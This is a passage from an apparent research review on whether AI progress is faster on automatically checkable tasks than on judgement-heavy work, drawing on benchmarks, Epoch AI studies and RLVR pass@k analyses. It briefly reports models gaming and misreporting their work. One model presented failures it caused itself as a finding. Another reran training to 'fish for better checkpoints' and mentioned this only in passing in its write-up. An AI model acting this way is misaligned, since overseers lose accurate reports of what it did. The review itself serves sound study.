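Ordinary measurement error could hide the difference in the first three periods. Anthropic's open-ended coding sessions are already past any plateau below 76%, but their outcomes are often checkable. Research taste may or may not plateau later. Ord's guess would gain support if scores on hard-to-check tasks levelled off while scores on checkable tasks kept rising.

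### Later tests of judgement

Two tests published in August 2026 come closer to the kind of work in dispute. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measured reasoning on questions in philosophy, AI risk and similar fields, where people have to rely mainly on argument. Sixty percent of the index depends on how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts. Another 20% tests consistency, such as never giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory.

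The scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that ideal performance would earn only about 85 on the argument ratings, because experts' ratings are noisy. The maximum for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

This is better evidence of spread than the coding sessions, since no experiment can settle most of the questions. But the index scores models against ratings of the arguments, nearly all made by one researcher, Emery Cooper, so a model can raise its score by learning to agree with her. The index also tests only how well models judge arguments, not how well they write them. Cooper and colleagues say that models are typically worse at tasks that no one can verify by experiment or mathematics.

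Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested research taste more directly by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Opus 5, the leader on the conceptual reasoning index, did about as well as chance. The margin of error for each model was roughly 10 points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Still, Opus 5's results on the two tests suggest that a model can be good at judging philosophical arguments but poor at choosing research projects.

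Researchers also found the task hard, and Baig and colleagues estimate that they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement reached 77% after the researchers had talked in pairs and the team had kept only confident judgements with a clear difference in score. Fable 5's accuracy rose to 69% when the two proposals addressed different research questions, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

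Poor taste may matter less when a model can easily test its ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models, such as deception. They chose problems where public benchmarks could measure success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. The agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used. These results support Favaro and Clark's point about trial and error, but only for research where a benchmark can show which idea is better.

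Anthropic also wants to train models directly on work that no program can score. Its job advertisement for a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* invites experts in philosophy, law, economics and other fields to design reinforcement-learning environments for questions with "no single checkable answer". If future Claude models train in those environments, higher scores on such questions will no longer show that the ability came from practice on mathematics and code.

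## Whether progress has been faster on checkable tasks

Progress in mathematics and programming sped up when reasoning models arrived. The most detailed evidence is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well the curves predicted later results. On three of the measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so the study doesn't show whether progress also sped up in other kinds of work.

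### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI used these measures:

- Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.
- METR's time horizon. Epoch AI took its logarithm, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.
- A mathematics index, built from results on contest problems and research-level problems.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code and a program scores how accurately the result classifies data.

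A percentage score is a poor measure of progress over several years, because it can't rise past 100% and it treats easy and hard questions alike. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI instead estimated an ability θ for each model from its record on individual questions:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units stronger has an 88% chance. The estimate can keep rising after a model reliably answers the easy questions, as long as the index contains harder ones.

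The eight curves range from constant progress to progress that becomes infinite:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and change of speed when reasoning models arrived |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or a trend with a single breakpoint | Constant speed, or one change of speed |
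| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speed keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speed rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

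A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later data that it had left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to results up to June 2024, forecast later results and measured the errors, mainly over the following six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation at a time, until it had used all the data. To check whether the best-ranked curve depended on a few data points, it also dropped parts of the data and ranked the curves again. The broad conclusions held whether it included every record-setting model or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

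Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then followed a line two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. The time horizon is on a log scale, so the length of task a model can complete doubles in a third to a half of the time it took before.

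Epoch AI can't determine the exact growth rate, because several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well on any one measure. It also can't isolate the cause, because within a few months developers began using more computing power on each answer, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The speedup has continued, however. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the ECI in November 2026 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

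### The checkable benchmark that did not speed up

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, and a single straight line gave the best forecast. A program scores this benchmark, just as it does a mathematics contest, so automatic scoring alone doesn't guarantee faster progress.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's unusual rules may explain the flat trend. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. This fits Karpathy's remark that users depend on what the labs choose to train. Epoch AI also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

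Developers also progress unevenly across checkable fields. Lee splits the ECI by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The gaps are small, but checkability alone can't easily explain them, since programs can score both subjects.

### Proofs that a computer can check

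The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

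Even this achievement involved some human judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

Checking also lets developers benefit from a model that usually fails. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A success rate of about 9% is very useful when proof checkers and referees can pick out the successes. It would be harder to find the best 9% of 4,000 business strategies, because they can't be checked in the same way.

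### Models on a research group's own tasks

Epoch AI has also tested models on work its staff do. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and they are graded by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

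In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. The output for every task would still have needed revision or a complete redo if an employee had submitted it. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

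*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of a second round that Epoch AI ran in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on the ECI, so a 17-point gap on office work suggests that benchmark scores miss something that matters for such work. It could be taste, or something more ordinary, such as care in following a long brief.

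These results establish a gap in performance on one employer's tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast models are improving. Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between the two rounds and OpenAI's gained none, and two rounds a few weeks apart are not enough to establish a trend.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two tests of AI research from October 2026 led to very different conclusions about what models can do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments after someone else has set the problem. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so that the model's programming skill isn't mistaken for research skill.

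The eight tasks include curating pretraining data and defending models against hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked through the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach it

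If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

Whether progress in this skill has accelerated depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But their final scores, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. Models became much quicker at reaching a given result, but their best results did not improve at a matching pace.

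TasteVal is a test of judgement in an easily checkable setting. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. To see what happens without that help, Jaffe and Sherburn took four of the tasks and hid the scoring function, the validation data and the scores. They tested an older and a newer model:

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
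| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Newer model's lead over the older | 8.0 times | 9.5 times |

This comparison comes unusually close to a direct test of relative speed, because only the feedback changed. Hiding the score cut both models' multipliers by half or more, but the newer model's lead stayed about the same. Jaffe and Sherburn find no evidence that progress is slower in the hidden version. With only four tasks, however, neither drop was statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a real difference in speed. The experts never attempted the hidden version, so its multipliers probably understate how the models compare with people.

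The models also had weaknesses that don't show in the average. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A Claude model classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this is weak evidence about whether people are more inventive than the models.

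*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test called InnovationEval. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper it came from.

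GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

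InnovationEval is a checkable task because a program can score a finished training technique, but models did badly on it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of the original result, which suggests that the failure came from trouble carrying out a known idea as well as a lack of ideas. Owen and Bye still call progress exceptionally fast and think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

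Models do not choose the problem in either test. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Similarity is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because a proposal better than anything the field later published would score poorly.

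### What human readers prefer

Few studies have had people compare writing by reasoning models with writing by other models. OpenAI's 2024 comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o is now mainly of historical interest. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model and the other from a non-reasoning model by the same company.

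| Comparison | Human votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which a model judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning length, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4% to 77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7% to 80.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4% to 57.5% | 95% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the readers' overall preferences show no clear advantage for either kind of model, though they don't rule out a large one. The readers also agreed very little with each other. On narrower questions, they thought that GPT-5's stories showed more empathy, and that R1's provoked more emotion than V3's.

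The DeepSeek comparison is more informative about training than the GPT comparison, because R1 and V3 started from the same base model, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many other ways. R1 and V3 still differ in more than reinforcement learning, and all of these models are old by late 2026.

The model judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, which would suggest that reasoning models write far better fiction, but the readers disagreed. The judge's developers had tuned it to match human ratings of earlier stories, yet part of its preference tracked sentence length. This is a reason for caution about scores such as R1's large gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, where a language model also did the judging.

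Nathan Lambert offers anecdotal evidence from GPT-4.5 in a talk published as Interconnects' *Crafting a good (reasoning) model* (2025). OpenAI reportedly used ten times as much computing power for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and its benchmark scores barely rose, while reasoning models were making large gains. Yet people liked GPT-4.5 a lot, partly for its humor. Lambert thinks competition leads labs to push measurable skills so hard that "a lot of the unmeasurable becomes a second priority goal". If he is right, hard-to-check work may have lagged partly because developers put off working on it.

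### Persuasion

Models have become very strong at persuasion, a task far from mathematics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

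In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months.

The immediate cause seems to be how much information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

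The finding shows that models can excel outside mathematics and code, but it is unclear what part of training made them excel. The experiments pooled reasoning models with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and did not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that practice on checkable tasks was responsible. The finding also doesn't show that models have good judgement, since a persuasive case for a policy can be a bad reason to adopt it. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This makes human ratings an unreliable measure of progress on free-form work, because they may rise as models become more convincing, even if their advice gets no better.

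### Why slow progress is hard to detect

Wei noted that benchmarks rarely become popular if their tasks are hard to check. Hong and colleagues see the same bias toward checkable tasks in benchmarks generally, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports it in tests of AI research. Epoch AI found that its main constraint was a shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models, and would like to add some from outside programming and mathematics. Mathematics therefore has a long record in which a speedup is easy to see. Strategy and advice have no comparable record, and its absence doesn't show how fast progress has been.

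Noise makes the problem worse. In the short-story experiment, each comparison rested on 140 human judgements, and the margin of error on GPT-5's 60% was about 17 points. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size. Reducing this one to 5 points would therefore take roughly 12 times as many judgements, from more readers and on more stories, whereas a program can mark that many mathematics answers almost instantly.

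Noisy labels also make real progress look smaller. Suppose a benchmark asks which of two research proposals is better and uses experts' choices as the answer key. Let p be the chance that the model picks the better proposal and c the chance that the experts did. If their mistakes are independent:

measured agreement = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)

With c = 0.8, a model that improved from 60% to 90% would appear to have improved from 56% to 74%, a gain of 18 points instead of 30. A mathematics test with a correct answer key would show the full 30-point gain.

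Benchmark designers can reduce the noise by leaving out cases that experts disagree on, as Anthropic did for TASTE. But the remaining cases have the clearest answers, so the test covers the most checkable part of a hard-to-check skill.

Task selection can also make models look worse than they are. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from its staff test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. That was reasonable for a test of what remains to automate. But if designers keep dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay flat for years while models take over more of the work.

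A fair comparison of the speed of progress would need a fixed set of essays, plans and advice from models released over several years. The same people would have to grade all of it blind and together, because their standards may rise as they get used to better models. Researchers wouldn't have to wait years, since they can still run many older models. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, for example, went back to GPT-4, from 2023.

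## Evidence that training makes existing abilities more reliable

A model's benchmark score can rise because it has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it has become more consistent on problems it used to solve only occasionally. For the open models that academic groups could afford to train in 2025, most of the evidence pointed to greater consistency. If this holds generally, RLVR makes a model more reliable on a range of problems largely set by pretraining.

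### Counting successes over many attempts

To separate the two, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success, pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, researchers average this over the problems. They don't know p, and drawing just k answers to see whether any is right gives a noisy result. Yue and colleagues use a standard estimator that takes n samples, where n is at least k and c of the samples are correct:

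pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. If a model gets 2 of 8 samples right and k is 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong answers, which gives 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. Substituting 2/8 for p in the first formula gives 0.68, and the result of this shortcut is too low on average.

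A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. For example, on a benchmark with two problems, the base model might solve problem A with probability 0.10 and problem B with probability 0.02. After training, it might solve A with probability 0.90 and never solve B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
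| 13 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and almost always solves both problems within 256. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain such crossovers by arguing that training pushes the success rate towards certainty on some problems and lowers it on others.

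No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model never solves a problem. Wang and colleagues point out that after 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%. The base model in the example would fail all 128 attempts at problem B about 7.5% of the time.

### Where base models catch up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task. Most of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family.

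| Kind of task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Each pair of models received the same prompts, without worked examples, and in most tests could write up to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6, which makes sampling less random than at the neutral setting of 1. The models chose only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Yue and colleagues took up to 128, 256 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the test.

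The trained models did better at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks, and the programming and image tests followed the same pattern. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Even a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME eventually lost its lead.

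Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it went:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
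| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On new problems, pass@1 rose by only 3 points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Some of the later training looks like overfitting to a small set of problems, which a developer with more data might avoid.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with PPO, GRPO and four related methods (Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). Pass@1 on new problems ended between 23.8% and 28.1%, more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, much of the possible improvement was still unrealized. But three of the six trained models beat the base model at k = 256, by up to 0.6 points. The experiment is therefore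 better evidence that training failed to widen the range of solvable problems than that training narrowed it.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Two models could have the same pass@256 but solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

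They also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For this they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum over all tokens of log P(token | problem and earlier tokens))

Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the most typical of the base model's own solutions. They concluded that training had added no new lines of reasoning, but they ran this test on only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model per problem.

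Perplexity is also an average, so it can stay low even when a few improbable tokens make the whole solution far less likely. Suppose the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.8, for a perplexity of 1.25. If it instead gives ten of those tokens a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.34, but the base model becomes about 10²⁹ times less likely to write the whole solution.

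Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate R1's solutions, and that version scored clearly higher than the base model across the whole pass@k curve. Pass@k can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. The comparison doesn't show that imitation is better in general, because the small model was copying a much larger one that had itself learned through reinforcement learning.

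A simpler explanation for the crossing, that trained models give less varied answers and so benefit less from extra attempts, accounts for only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly at large k but stayed behind the base model.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a right answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is bad, and the chance of a lucky guess rises with the number of attempts. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.75¹⁶). Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A base model could therefore overtake a trained one just by guessing more widely.

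Yue and colleagues responded by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer correctly without writing any reasoning, which cut the set from 30 problems to 18.

| Test | Base model: problems with at least one sound solution | Trained model: problems with at least one sound solution |
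|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The paper's AIME count leaves out one base-model problem as ambiguous. The grading may also have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions the paper prints as correct is for a problem about town residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

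The programming results are harder to put down to luck, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the guessing objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by proposing CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning (chain of thought) are correct. The estimator stays the same, except that c becomes the number of samples that pass both checks. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that DAPO's developers had trained from it, and used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to judge the reasoning.

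On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 contest, which was held too late for its problems to be in the base model's training data. The difference was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training didn't improve performance on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think this is because the model was trained only on mathematics problems with integer answers.

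This evidence weakens the claim that base models can already solve everything their trained versions can, at least on hard contests. It comes from only one pair of models and relied on a judge model that sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts, though Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and read some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge was distilled from R1, so it might also be biased toward the long, explicit style that RLVR tends to produce.

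Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let q be the share of samples with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group, GRPO's average advantage for sound reasoning is:

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound reasoning about −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common whenever α is greater than β. But the model has to produce some sound solutions first, so the argument fits the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable.

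In practice, the effect on reasoning is uneven. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the trained model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flaws. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the written reasoning generally became easier to verify, but on some tasks it still had almost no effect on the answer.

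### Who can use a rare correct answer

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a person who asks a model a question once and reads one reply. Yue and colleagues accept this, and say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical value. For most users, the trained model in the two-problem example is much better, even though it can no longer solve problem B.

Hundreds of attempts at a problem become useful when tests or a proof checker can pick out the correct ones, which are otherwise hard to tell from the wrong ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small base model answered each 2024 AIME problem 16 times, at least one answer was right on 36.7% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 16.7%.

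Large-k results therefore measure an ability that some people can use, mainly on checkable tasks, though using it takes more compute as k grows. They are much weaker evidence of how a model will perform for someone who wants advice.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, even a poor reward might work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

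| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues attribute their effect to the clipping step in GRPO, the training algorithm, which keeps each update small. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Over many random updates, this can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the results of random rewards varied by chance from run to run.

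Before it was trained with meaningless rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right roughly twice as often as the others. After the training, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues got much of the gain without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

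Correct rewards still clearly beat all the others on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were too recent for the model to have seen. The effects of the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from meaningless rewards or got worse. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say the large gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability.

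Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the size of such gains. They examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most gave the models lower scores before reinforcement learning than the models' developers had reported or standardized tests had measured. Better prompts and sampling settings could produce much of the improvement. This casts doubt on the size of the published gains from reinforcement learning, but it supports the broader point that some of them involve no new reasoning.

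Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards push Qwen2.5 models into recalling stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* treats the explanation as unsettled, partly because some researchers think the clipping effect is too weak to matter and have found gains in other model families.

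Memorized test questions can't easily explain a more recent experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model on prompts that told it to solve "the math problem" but contained only random tokens where the problem should be, and rewarding it by coin toss. Its accuracy on held-out questions still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Training can therefore produce a large gain by bringing out what a model already knows, though this doesn't show that correct rewards produce gains in the same way.

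### Better sampling from untrained models

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of RLVR from base models by changing only the sampling method. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, which worked best, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is pure sharpening, since the method uses only the base model's own probabilities.

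Lowering the temperature is similar to power sampling but works one token at a time. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. Sampling at the corresponding low temperature weights the two openings by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it picks the first only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so it picks the first 84% of the time. It favors openings that lead to one likely answer over those that lead to several less likely ones.

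No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the method. The model writes some text, returns to a random point and rewrites the rest. The program then keeps or rejects the new version, depending mainly on how likely the base model finds each one. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
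|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

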